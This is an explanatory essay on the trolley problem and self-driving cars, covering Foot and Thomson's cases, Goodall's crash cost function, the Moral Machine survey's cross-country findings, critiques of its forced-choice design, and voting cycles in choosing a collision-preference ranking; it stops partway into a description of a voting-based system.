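# Why the trolley problem is hard to apply to self-driving cars: moral disagreement between cultures, limits on encoding preferences in real time, and the rarity of unavoidable crashes

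## Trolley cases, the trolley problem and the self-driving car

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may cause one death in order to prevent several. It grew out of imagined cases in which a runaway tram or trolley will kill somebody and the person at the controls can only choose who. Engineers, philosophers, psychologists and journalists have since applied such cases to self-driving cars, asking whom a car should hit if it cannot avoid a crash. Many people have proposed giving the car a ranking of whom to spare before it goes on the road. Critics argue that no such ranking can usefully be built, because cultures disagree about what it should contain, driving software cannot easily represent and apply it in the time available before a crash, and real crashes almost never involve such a choice.

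### From Foot's tram to Thomson's footbridge

The runaway tram first appeared in an essay about abortion, Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot was examining a Catholic doctrine on which a person may sometimes bring about a harm that he foresees but may not aim at the same harm. To test it, she compared two cases. In the first, rioters hold five hostages and demand that a judge punish somebody for a crime, and the judge can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can steer it from one narrow track, where five men are working, onto another, where one man is working. Both cases exchange one life for five. Foot wanted to know why most people would have the driver steer towards the one man but are appalled at the judge.

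Her answer distinguished negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he has negative duties on both sides and should cause the least injury he can. The judge has a negative duty not to kill the innocent man but only a positive duty to rescue the hostages, and negative duties are generally stronger.

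*The Trolley Problem* (Judith Jarvis Thomson, 1985) challenges the principle that killing one person is worse than letting five die. In its Bystander at the Switch case, the trolley's driver has fainted, and a passerby can throw a switch to divert the trolley from five workmen onto one. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody, so on that principle he ought to leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he may throw it. Yet a surgeon with five dying patients may not cut up a healthy visitor for his organs, and a person on a footbridge may not push a fat man into the trolley's path to stop it, even though each act would also kill one person to save five.

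Thomson argued that the difference between the surgeon and the bystander cannot be that only the surgeon uses his victim. In her variant of the bystander's case, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs that man to be there, just as the surgeon needs his donor, yet Thomson still thought he could turn the trolley. She proposed instead that the bystander makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, and that turning a trolley does not in itself violate anyone's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge does. She admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain exactly this exemption. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection of essays, records that she later changed her mind and denied that the bystander may throw the switch at all. Other contributors to the collection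 think she was right the first time, so philosophers disagree about some of the verdicts that a theory is supposed to explain.

### A case is not the problem

Each of these stories is a trolley case, an imagined situation in which harm is certain and an agent can only choose who suffers it. The trolley problem is the philosophical problem of explaining why people judge similar trolley cases differently. Thomson gave that name to the question of why the bystander may turn the trolley when the surgeon may not operate, which requires comparing two cases. Later usage is broader and less consistent. Lillehammer notes that Barbara Fried, a critic of the whole genre, applies the label to any moral reasoning from schematic examples with fixed outcomes. The New Statesman (2025) explained the problem to general readers as a puzzle about the difference between the switch and the footbridge, while much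 writing on cars uses the phrase for any crash that involves a nasty choice.

Rob Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, thinks the loose usage has done real damage. It encourages people to treat trolley cases as models of the road by finding a case that looks like a crash, deciding what to do in it, and programming the car to do the same. Critics of this procedure object that real roads differ from trolley cases. Lawlor considers these differences essential, because he takes trolley cases to work like laboratory experiments, which isolate one variable and need not resemble the world outside.

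Lawlor gives an example in which six people run into the road ahead of a car that has no time to stop. The first gets clear of the car's lane, the other five do not, and a seventh person has stayed on the pavement. The car can carry on into the five, swerve one way into the first runner, or swerve the other way into the person on the pavement. The equivalent trolley case has five people straight ahead and one on each of two side tracks. Someone who would willingly divert the trolley onto either side track will probably be reluctant to send the car onto the pavement, and explaining that difference is the trolley problem applied to driving. Lawlor's explanation is that a pavement is a protected space, and that it should stay protected even when driving onto it would save lives.

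A solution to the trolley problem, then, would be a principle about when a person may cause harm. The public argument about self-driving cars has mostly been about whom to hit instead, and it has used individual trolley cases as survey questions or software specifications. The three reasons are objections to using the cases this way, and they do not affect Thomson's puzzle.

### How the cases reached the road

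Sven Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, traces an early version of the problem to a 1996 book by the philosopher Frances Kamm. She imagined a self-driving ambulance whose makers had to program it in advance either to rush patients to hospital even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. Noah Goodall (2014) brought the worry to transport engineering in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, arguing that automated vehicles will almost certainly crash, that what they do before certain crashes has a moral component, and that there is no obvious way to encode complex human morals in software.

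For the first claim Goodall offered a car waiting at a red light with queued vehicles on every side and a distracted truck driver coming up behind. Perfect sensors and instant reactions would not save it from a collision. The second claim rests on timing. A human driver decides how to crash on the spot, whereas a programmer settles the car's response months or years earlier, with time to think and no panic to plead. Goodall illustrated it with a bus that veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can go off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for itself alone. It can meet the bus head-on, a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus corrects its course and otherwise produces a severe crash for both. Goodall wrote down a primitive formula for comparing the three:

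$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here X is the set of possible outcomes x of one candidate path, P is the probability of an outcome if the car takes that path, and s is a number for how bad the outcome is. The software multiplies badness by probability, adds up the results for each path and takes the path with the lowest total. As an invented example, suppose the plunge off the bridge has a severity of 10 and the head-on crash 6, both certain if the car takes those paths, while the failed squeeze has a severity of 15 and a 90 per cent chance of happening. The totals are 10, 6 and 13.5, so the car hits the bus head-on. If the programmer then decides that a bus full of passengers doubles the severity of any crash involving it, the totals become 10, 12 and 27, and the car goes off the bridge, even though the physics is the same. Goodall thought that the hardest technical part was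 estimating the outcomes and their probabilities, and that the hardest moral part was choosing s.

The third claim came from trying to fill in s or replace it with rules. A rule against ever injuring a human, read literally, would forbid hard braking, which can cause whiplash. Under a rule to minimise the repair and injury bill, the car would steer towards the cheaper of two vehicles, or towards the motorcyclist wearing a helmet. Despite these problems, Goodall proposed starting with a few rules that nearly everybody accepts and adding machine learning later, within the limits those rules set.

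The example people remembered was simpler. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, described a car approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs out, trips and lies in front of the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar was interested in who should make this choice. He thought designers had no right answer they could apply in every case, and he compared the choice to decisions about medical treatment at the end of life, which doctors leave to the patient. He also defined the trolley problem as a name for unavoidable crash scenarios, and Lawlor specifically corrects that definition. A year later the philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Nyholm quotes, described the trolley problem as "one that may now occur in the real world". Newspapers took up the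 theme from about 2015, and a team of psychologists and behavioural economists asked millions of people about cartoon versions of such crashes in an online survey, the Moral Machine.

Not every alarming situation on a road is a trolley case. Three conditions have to hold together:

- Unavoidability: a collision is imminent and nothing can prevent it.
- Control: the agent can still choose how the harm falls.
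- Certainty: the agent knows what each option will lead to.

The tunnel case meets all three conditions by stipulation. Goodall's car at the red light cannot avoid a collision but has almost no control over who gets hurt. The car facing the bus on the bridge has plenty of control but no certainty, and a collision is not strictly unavoidable because the bus might swing back into its own lane. Outcomes are never certain in real driving, so a looser term is useful. An unavoidable collision is a state from which every manoeuvre the car can physically perform ends in a collision. A dilemma crash is an unavoidable collision in which at least two manoeuvres are possible and they harm different people. Even this definition may be hard to meet. Nyholm reports an argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that a car going fast enough to make a crash unavoidable will have no time left for a meaningful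 choice.

### The ranking, and where it would sit in the car

A collision-preference hierarchy is a ranking, fixed in advance, of which people or things a car should most avoid hitting when it cannot avoid them all. A simple one might put pedestrians and cyclists at the top, then people in other vehicles, then animals, then property. Under this ranking, a car that cannot stop for a cyclist, with an oncoming car on one side and a fence on the other, would steer into the fence. Few people would object to that. But the ranking omits the car's own passengers, whom hitting the fence may injure, so it cannot resolve Millar's tunnel case. It also cannot determine which way to steer when there is a pedestrian on either side. For that, somebody would have to add entries for numbers, age, or who was crossing legally, and people disagree about how to rank those.

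The ranking would have to work inside an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive a car without a human watching the road. In the classic design, the system repeats four steps many times a second. First, it senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and laser scanners, and software estimates what each object is, where it is and how fast it is moving. Second, it predicts what each object may do over the next few seconds, usually as several possibilities with a probability for each. Third, a component called the motion planner compares candidate paths and speeds using a cost function, a formula that gives each candidate a number, and picks the candidate with the lowest number. (Goodall's sum is a simple cost function.) Fourth, the system turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration, within the limits of the tyres' grip. A ranking would naturally go into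 the planner, but the planner can use only the information it gets from sensing and prediction, so it cannot favour a child over an adult unless an earlier step has told them apart. Some developers instead train an end-to-end network, a single neural network that goes from sensor data to a driving path, which has no separate planning step where anyone could write in a ranking.

### Three arguments against a ranking

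The argument from disagreement runs as follows.

1. A collision-preference hierarchy imposes risks on everyone who uses the road, so it needs to be one that those people could accept.
2. People in different cultures rank the possible victims differently.
3. No procedure that all sides accept would settle which ranking to use.
4. So a ranking cannot be agreed.

The argument from encoding is about machinery.

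1. A ranking can guide a car only if the software can recognise the features it mentions, predict whom each manoeuvre would harm, and compare the results in the time left before impact.
2. Sensors and predictions are not reliable enough for this in the last moments before a crash.
3. Moral preferences, once turned into numbers, rules or training data, produce choices that the people who hold those preferences would reject.
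4. So a ranking that does what its authors want cannot be built.

The argument from rarity leaves both of those questions alone.

1. A collision-preference hierarchy makes a difference only in a dilemma crash.
2. Dilemma crashes almost never happen, because a car that drives carefully can nearly always brake or steer clear before it reaches one.
3. A rule that would almost never apply is not worth the trouble of agreeing on it, building it and testing it.
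4. So a ranking is not needed.

These three arguments lead to different conclusions, and a person may accept any one of them and reject the others, though writers often treat them as one. If a government passed a law ranking whom to spare and its citizens were content with it, that would answer the argument from disagreement within its borders, but it would not help a car tell an adult from a child at night. An engineer might be sure that a car could apply any ranking, and equally sure that no two countries would choose the same one. Someone else might think that a ranking could be both agreed and built, but still consider the work wasted because a car would hardly ever need it. Different evidence also bears on each argument: surveys of moral opinion for disagreement, tests of sensors and planning software for encoding, and crash records for rarity.

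Goodall's claims do not correspond exactly to these arguments either. The claim about software is an early and milder form of the argument from encoding. The claim that automated cars will crash seems to answer the argument from rarity, but only weakly, since the car at the red light crashes without having had a choice of victims. A defender of rankings needs evidence of crashes that involve such a choice, or a reason to want a rule even if the choice rarely arises.

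Better technology weakens the argument from encoding, because a car that sees further and predicts more accurately is better placed to apply a ranking. It also strengthens the argument from rarity, because the same car will brake sooner and get into fewer dilemma crashes. Every premise above concerns crashes, so none of the three conclusions automatically applies to how a car spreads risk in ordinary driving, such as how much room it leaves a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way.

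## What the Moral Machine found about agreement and disagreement between countries

The argument from disagreement holds only if people in different cultures rank the possible victims of a crash differently. The largest survey of these rankings is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors cartoons of a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked what the car should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. It found that players in almost every country preferred to spare the same kinds of victim, and that the substantial differences between countries were mostly in how strong those preferences were.

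### Thirteen dilemmas a session

The team opened the site in June 2016, later translated it from English into nine other languages, and analysed the answers that about 2.3 million people had given by December 2017. Each session had 13 dilemmas in which the car could stay in its lane or swerve. Either choice killed between one and five characters, and the player clicked on the outcome they preferred. The twenty characters included a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, an elderly man, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Players knew exactly who stood where and that everybody in the car's path would die.

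The researchers wanted to measure nine factors at once. Six concern the victims: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, women or men, young or old, fit or large, and higher or lower social status. Every session contained two dilemmas on each of these six. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that for an age dilemma, the program drew up to five matched pairs, such as a boy and an elderly man, and put the younger of each pair on one side and the older on the other. For a dilemma about numbers, it put identical characters on both sides and added up to four more to one side. The other three factors varied at random in these twelve dilemmas: whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the group was in the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians were crossing with the signal or against it. This scheme can produce about 26 million different dilemmas. The thirteenth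 dilemma in each session was a random mixture of characters.

The two groups in an age dilemma were always the same size, so only the random dilemmas could offer a choice between sparing one child and sparing three pensioners.

### The average marginal component effect

A player who saves a boy may be saving him because he is young, because he is crossing legally, or because the car need not swerve to miss him. To separate these influences the team calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each factor. This is the change in the probability of being spared that one attribute makes, averaged over all the other attributes. For age it is

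$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_{r} P(r)\,\big[\Pr(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}, r) - \Pr(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}, r)\big]$$

where r is one combination of the other attributes and P(r) is the weight that combination gets in the average. Suppose a small invented survey contains 200 dilemmas, each with a young group facing an old one, and that only one other thing varies.

| Where the groups are | Dilemmas | Players spare the young | Players spare the old | Difference |
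|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the crossing | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.60 |
| One on the crossing, one in the car | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.40 |

The AMCE of being young is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50. If the survey had shown the first kind of dilemma three times as often as the second, simple pooling would have given 0.55, even with no change in anyone's opinion. The Moral Machine showed scenes without pedestrian signals more often than scenes with them, so Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this imbalance.

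Since a young group always faced an old one, the two probabilities add up to one, and an AMCE of 0.50 means that 75 per cent of decisions spared the young and 25 per cent spared the old. The share of decisions for the favoured side is (1 + AMCE) / 2. An AMCE of zero means an even split, and a negative one means that most decisions favoured the other side.

### Results for the world as a whole

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE for age was 0.49, so players chose the young in roughly three decisions out of four. Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving would forbid a car to act on that preference. Players moderately preferred to spare people crossing legally, and fitness and gender had smaller effects. Players also slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers, and staying in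 lane over swerving. The AMCE for staying in lane was only 0.06.

The team also compared single characters with an adult man or woman. Players were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than the adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. They were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They were less likely to spare the criminal than the dog, but more likely to spare the criminal than the cat.

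Nearly half a million players filled in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences. For instance, men and women both tended to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

### Three groups of countries

For the comparison between countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 that had at least 100 respondents each and calculated the nine AMCEs separately for every one. They then converted each AMCE into a z-score, which is the country's distance from the average country in standard deviations. A clustering program began with every country as a group of its own and kept merging the two groups whose merger added least to the variation within groups. Near the top of the resulting tree were three large branches:

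- Western: North America and many European countries, with Scandinavia and the Commonwealth countries forming smaller groups inside it.
- Eastern: Asian countries such as Japan, China and Taiwan, together with Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and other mainly Islamic countries.
- Southern: Latin America, along with France and a number of territories once under French leadership.

Players in the Eastern countries had much weaker preferences for sparing the young and people of higher social status than players elsewhere, and players in the Southern countries had much stronger ones. Southern players also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and people crossing legally varied little in strength among the three groups.

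Language does not seem to explain the grouping, because nearly the same groups appeared when the researchers used only answers from players who had looked at the pictures without opening the written description. The number of groups is partly a matter of choice. The researchers also cut the tree into nine groups and compared them with nine cultural regions from the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard chart of the world's values. Pairing each group with one region matched about 54 per cent of the countries, well above what random groupings achieved. Many countries still did not fall in the region paired with their group.

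Several national characteristics were correlated with the preferences. Awad and colleagues measured these correlations with Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings of the same countries and ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

- Individualism: players in countries that score higher on a standard index of individualism had a stronger preference for saving more people (ρ = 0.50) and for saving the young (0.43). The researchers linked the second result to the respect that collectivist cultures give to older members of the community.
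- Rule of law: players in countries with stronger legal institutions were harder on jaywalkers (0.30), and so were players in richer countries (0.34).
- Inequality: players in countries with more unequal incomes favoured high-status characters more (0.41).
- Cultural distance from the United States: the further a country's answers to the World Values Survey lay from American answers, the further its Moral Machine preferences lay from American ones (0.49).

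These correlations are moderate, and the researchers did not claim they were causal. Some of the effects are also small in absolute terms. A rise of one standard deviation in the rule-of-law score, a large difference between two countries, went with a rise of only 3.4 percentage points in the preference for sparing people who cross legally.

### Direction and strength

Two countries can differ in the direction of a preference, with most players in one sparing the young and most players in the other sparing the old, or only in its strength. The clusters do not distinguish these cases, because a z-score measures distance from the average country, which may have a strong preference. Suppose the average AMCE for age were 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A country at 0.42 would have a z-score of −1.6 and look like an outlier that disfavours the young, yet its players would still have spared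 the young in 71 per cent of decisions.

The raw AMCEs are clearer. Awad and colleagues plotted them for all 130 countries in the supplement. The approximate spreads are below, though a few countries may lie slightly outside them.

| Preference | Range of country AMCEs | Share of decisions for the favoured side |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65 to 85% |
| More over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 to 80% |
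| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 to 80% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60 to 75% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63 to 73% |
| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53 to 63% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50 to 65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50 to 60% |
| Staying in lane over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50 to 55% |

Countries therefore differ almost entirely in how strong their preferences are. A few may have the opposite preference on the weakest factors, since Awad and colleagues wrote that players preferred to spare women in "nearly all" countries, which allows for exceptions. But on species, numbers and age, the three factors with the largest effects, no country came close to reversing the common preference.

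On age, the shares for the countries at the two ends of the range are about ten percentage points apart. Within each of those countries, 20 to 30 per cent of decisions went against the national majority. Players in Japan therefore disagreed with each other about sparing the child more than a comparison of the averages for Japan and Mexico would suggest.

Rescaled scores can easily hide this. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, takes its country scores from the Moral Machine's public website. For each factor, the website gives the country with the weakest preference among 117 countries a score of 0.00 and the country with the strongest a score of 1.00.

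| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher over lower status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's 0.00 means that its players had the weakest preference for saving more people among the 117 countries, not that they didn't care how many people died. The lowest AMCEs for numbers were around 0.4, so Japanese players would still have chosen the larger group in something like 70 per cent of decisions.

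### How a difference in strength can reverse a choice

Countries that agree on the direction of every preference could share a ranking if each dilemma involved only one factor. When two factors conflict, the ranking also depends on which one matters more, and countries can disagree about that even if they agree on every direction.

Cars in two invented countries follow a simple rule. The younger side gets the country's AMCE for age, the larger side gets the country's AMCE for number of people, and the car spares the side with the higher total.

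| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AMCE for being young | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| AMCE for being the larger group | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| One child or one pensioner | Spare the child | Spare the child |
| Three adults or one adult | Spare the three | Spare the three |
| One child or three pensioners | Spare the child (0.55 against 0.45) | Spare the pensioners (0.52 against 0.42) |

All four AMCEs lie within the ranges the Moral Machine found. The two countries agree on the choice between children and pensioners and on the choice between three people and one, but they prefer opposite outcomes in the last row.

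Some real pairs of countries fit this pattern. China has a stronger preference than Japan for saving more people and a weaker one for saving the young, and the United States differs from Mexico in the same way. If a car must choose between one child and a group of pensioners, a rule built from Chinese weights should switch to saving the pensioners at a smaller group size than a rule built from Japanese weights. China and Japan are both in the Eastern cluster, so a ranking that suits one country may not suit another in the same cluster.

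The data do not establish the point at which either country would switch. Adding AMCEs together is a crude model of how people weigh factors, and the sizes of different AMCEs depend partly on how the researchers built the dilemmas. For example, the dilemmas that tested age always put young people on one side and old people on the other. Awad and colleagues expected that giving equal weight to dilemmas with similar people on both sides would halve the AMCE for age and leave the AMCE for numbers unchanged. It is therefore risky to compare a country's AMCE for age with its AMCE for numbers. Comparing two countries on the same factor is safer because their players faced the same dilemmas.

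Reversals are probably less common than they would be if the factors varied independently. Across the 130 countries, the AMCEs for numbers and age had a correlation of 0.65, so players in a country who felt strongly about one usually felt strongly about the other, and the balance between the two varied less than either did alone. Still, reversals are the Moral Machine's best support for the argument from disagreement. Players everywhere would mostly accept the rule "people before animals", but a complete ranking that includes groups of different ages and sizes has to specify how much each factor counts relative to the others, and the evidence suggests that countries would set those weights differently.

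### Who played

The Moral Machine's players were people who had heard about the site and chose to visit it, not a sample drawn from each country's population. Those who filled in the survey were mostly men, mostly college-educated and mostly in their twenties or thirties, so the players' preferences may not represent those of their countries.

Awad and colleagues accepted this limit and said that policymakers should not treat their data as the final word. But they argued that drawing representative samples in so many countries, with nine factors to test, would have been close to impossible. They added that their players resembled the people most likely to buy the first driverless cars, and that the results fitted earlier findings on cultural differences, which would be surprising if the results were mostly noise.

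They also checked the American results by grouping players by age, gender, income and education and reweighting the groups to match census data. The only effect that changed much was the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. This supports the direction of the American preferences, provided that players think like non-players of the same age, gender, income and education. The team did not repeat the check for the other 129 countries.

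The comparison between countries is more vulnerable to unrepresentative sampling than the global result is, because players in a poor country may be much less typical of its population than players in a rich one. Awad and colleagues suggested that the link between inequality and favouring high-status characters may arise because high-status people are over-represented among the players, especially in very unequal countries. In that case, the correlation would partly reflect who took part in each country.

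Small samples also make a country's exact position on any of these scales unreliable. The country with the fewest respondents in the analysis had 101. A session contains two age dilemmas, so if each respondent played one session, the country's AMCE for age would rest on about 200 decisions. With a 75–25 split, the standard error of that AMCE is about 2 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 202) = 0.06, which makes the 95 per cent interval roughly 0.12 either way. That interval is wider than the whole range between countries. The country with the most respondents had 448,125 and does not have this problem.

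### The missing option to treat people equally

Moral Machine players had no way to say that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine had found preferences for unequal treatment because it forced people to choose. They recruited 2,352 people from roughly representative panels in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned them to one of two versions of a questionnaire. In the first version, participants had to choose, for each factor, which group a car should kill to save the other. The second version added the option of treating both groups' lives equally.

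The forced version closely reproduced the Moral Machine's global results, with 87.7 per cent choosing to save women over men. When participants could choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent did so for gender and about 80 per cent for age. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. Bigman and Gray asked readers to imagine a Moral Machine that made players choose between black and white pedestrians. The averages might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted cars to discriminate by race.

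In a published reply, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's answer options. The first two mentioned killing and the third did not, which they said made the third sound nicer than it was. They argued that it could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection with a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In that study, 92.6 per cent still supported ignoring gender and 84.7 per cent supported ignoring status, but 53.1 per cent now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues pointed out that the new wording had cut support for equal treatment by 16 percentage points or more on half of the questions.

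The reply also argued that players could have expressed indifference to age by ignoring it. If millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have fallen towards zero. The reply included unpublished data from the original site, where players could move a slider for each factor after the dilemmas. The midpoint meant equal treatment, and 585,531 players moved at least one slider.

- Species, numbers, age and crossing legally: the sliders still leaned clearly towards the side that the dilemmas had favoured.
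- Gender, fitness, pedestrians or passengers, and swerving or staying: the most common position was equality, which fits the small AMCEs.
- Social status: players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, but put the slider at equality.

The slider evidence is useful but not neutral, because each slider began at an estimate of the player's own preference, based on the dilemmas they had just answered, and people tend to stay near a starting point. The two teams' results on gender, fitness and status are closer than the tone of the exchange implies. Both suggest that most people would tell a car to ignore these traits when they can say so directly. On age, most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment, while most Moral Machine players leaned towards the young, and the two methods differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which result is nearer the truth.

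Some of the sharpest contrasts between the clusters concern gender, fitness and status. If people in every country would rather have the car ignore those factors, then they agree on the rule it should follow despite their different biases, which would weaken the argument from disagreement. But Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, and acknowledged that preferences may vary across cultures. The slider results in the reply combine all countries. Neither team reported how many people in countries such as Colombia or Indonesia would choose equal treatment if they could.

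### Certain deaths and certain identities

The Moral Machine also presented every outcome as certain. Players knew, for example, that one character was a doctor and that she would die if the car swerved, whereas a real car would have only uncertain estimates of both. The main part of the site also didn't include injury as a possible outcome. Awad and colleagues called these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but argued that they were necessary to keep the project manageable, since each added level of probability or injury would have multiplied the number of dilemmas.

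That is a fair defence of the survey as a measure of whom people would rather save when they know all the facts, but it does not supply a rule for a car that is 60 per cent sure it sees a child. Countries might also disagree about such a case in ways the AMCEs cannot predict, because attitudes to risk would matter as well as attitudes to age.

### Other studies across countries

Researchers have also compared countries using the original trolley cases, in which one person can be sacrificed to save five. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used a separate part of the Moral Machine website to present three of Thomson's cases to 70,000 people: Switch (the bystander at the switch), Loop (the side track that loops back) and Footbridge.

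On average across countries, 81 per cent of participants would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the levels varied. Americans were among the most willing to sacrifice the one, and Chinese and Japanese participants were among the least. Awad and colleagues noted that earlier studies had often compared these same countries and so had probably exaggerated the gap between East and West, because Asian countries differ greatly from one another.

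The researchers focused on relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships. It correlated with willingness to sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch and 0.64 in Footbridge. They suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy, and that this does them more harm where friends are hard to replace. Three-quarters of the survey-takers were male and three-quarters were under 32, the Moral Machine's usual bias, so the study is not an independent check on how that bias affects the results.

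Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, recruited their own participants through research teams in 45 countries and fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They were replicating an American finding that people object more to a sacrifice when it requires physical force against the victim. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Physical force lowered the average rating in all three groups of countries, again showing the same direction of effect, by 0.85 points in Eastern countries, 1.10 in Southern ones and 0.59 in Western ones.

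Bago and colleagues also tested whether physical force matters most when the victim's death is a means of saving the others and not a side effect, as it had in the American study. They found strong evidence of this in Western countries, but the evidence from Eastern and Southern countries was inconclusive once they applied all their exclusion rules. Those rules removed 80.6 per cent of the 27,502 participants, many of them because they already knew the trolley problem, and left only a few hundred people in some of the regional comparisons. The inconclusive result in the East may therefore reflect a small sample.

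Bago and colleagues also expected participants from collectivist cultures to react more strongly to physical force and intention, but they found no strong association between these reactions and individualism or collectivism. The Moral Machine's correlations with individualism concern numbers and age, so both results can be right. Together, though, they make it risky to predict what people in a country would want from a car from how individualist the country is.

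## Whether disagreement prevents a common rule

The Moral Machine results suggest that two countries' rankings would sometimes pick opposite victims, but that alone does not rule out a common rule. The argument from disagreement also depends on three unstated premises: that a rule needs the agreement of the people it affects, that it must be the same in every country, and that public preference should decide what it contains.

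### Rules without consensus

A rule that ranks whom a car should spare in a crash exposes people to a risk of death they never chose. Pedestrians cannot avoid sharing roads with cars, so it seems reasonable to ask for a ranking they could accept. If every car on a pensioner's street would steer towards her to avoid someone younger, she has reason to object, and the fact that most people voted for the rule does little to answer her objection.

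Legislatures make traffic laws without consensus, however. People disagree about speed limits, and a higher limit saves time for some people but leads to the deaths of others. Most people who wanted a different limit still obey the one the legislature sets, because they accept its right to decide. On this view, people need to accept a procedure but do not need to share a ranking of whom to save, so the argument depends entirely on its third step, that no procedure is acceptable to all sides. The comparison is imperfect, because a speed limit exposes everyone on the road to roughly the same danger, while a ranking by age singles out a group in advance, and it is less clear that a majority may impose such a ranking.

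### One rule for every country

A single rule would have advantages because carmakers sell the same models in many countries and people drive across borders. Separate rankings of whom to protect would require separate testing and approval for each market, and a family's place in the ranking would change when they drove from one country to another.

Moral disagreement between cultures does not mean that self-driving cars need a common rule. Countries already disagree about speed limits and which side of the road to drive on, and a self-driving car has to follow the local rules wherever it is. If a ranking of whom to protect in a crash were a table of weights, loading a different table at the border would be relatively easy. Visitors would be subject to the local ranking, as they are to other local traffic laws.

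Giving each country its own ranking would account for differences between cultures, but it would not remove disagreement, because Moral Machine players in the same country also disagreed with one another. Each country would still need a way to turn its citizens' conflicting opinions into one rule.

### Majorities that go in a circle

The obvious way to choose a common rule is to let the public decide. Philosophers have no agreed theory to use instead, and people may refuse to ride in or share the road with cars whose choices they find repugnant. But a majority may want something unjust, as Bigman and Gray illustrate with an imagined survey about black and white pedestrians. Constitutions protect certain rights from majority vote for this reason.

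Another, more technical difficulty, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, is that a majority may have no consistent ranking even when every voter has one. Suppose a car with failed brakes can swerve into a wall and kill its young passenger, carry on over a crossing and kill two adults walking against the signal, or mount the pavement and kill a pensioner. Three voters rank these options.

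| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Wall | Crossing | Pavement |
| Voter 2 | Crossing | Pavement | Wall |
| Voter 3 | Pavement | Wall | Crossing |

Each voter has understandable reasons. Voter 1 thinks that the pavement must always stay safe, and otherwise wants the fewest deaths. Voter 2 thinks that a car must never kill its own passenger, and otherwise prefers that it hit people who were breaking the rules. Voter 3 wants the fewest deaths and, if only one person is to die, prefers that the person be old.

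Voters 1 and 3 prefer the wall to the crossing, voters 1 and 2 prefer the crossing to the pavement, and voters 2 and 3 prefer the pavement to the wall. The majority preference is therefore circular, and whatever the car does, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative. When only two manoeuvres are possible, as in most of the imagined crashes, a majority vote among three people always gives an answer. But those answers cannot be combined into a single ranking written in advance, which is what a collision-preference hierarchy is.

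### A rule learned from votes

One team built a system that avoids cycles. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argued that where ethicists cannot supply agreed principles, a car can fall back on society's opinion. They used 18,254,285 Moral Machine decisions by 1,303,778 players, and their method has four steps:

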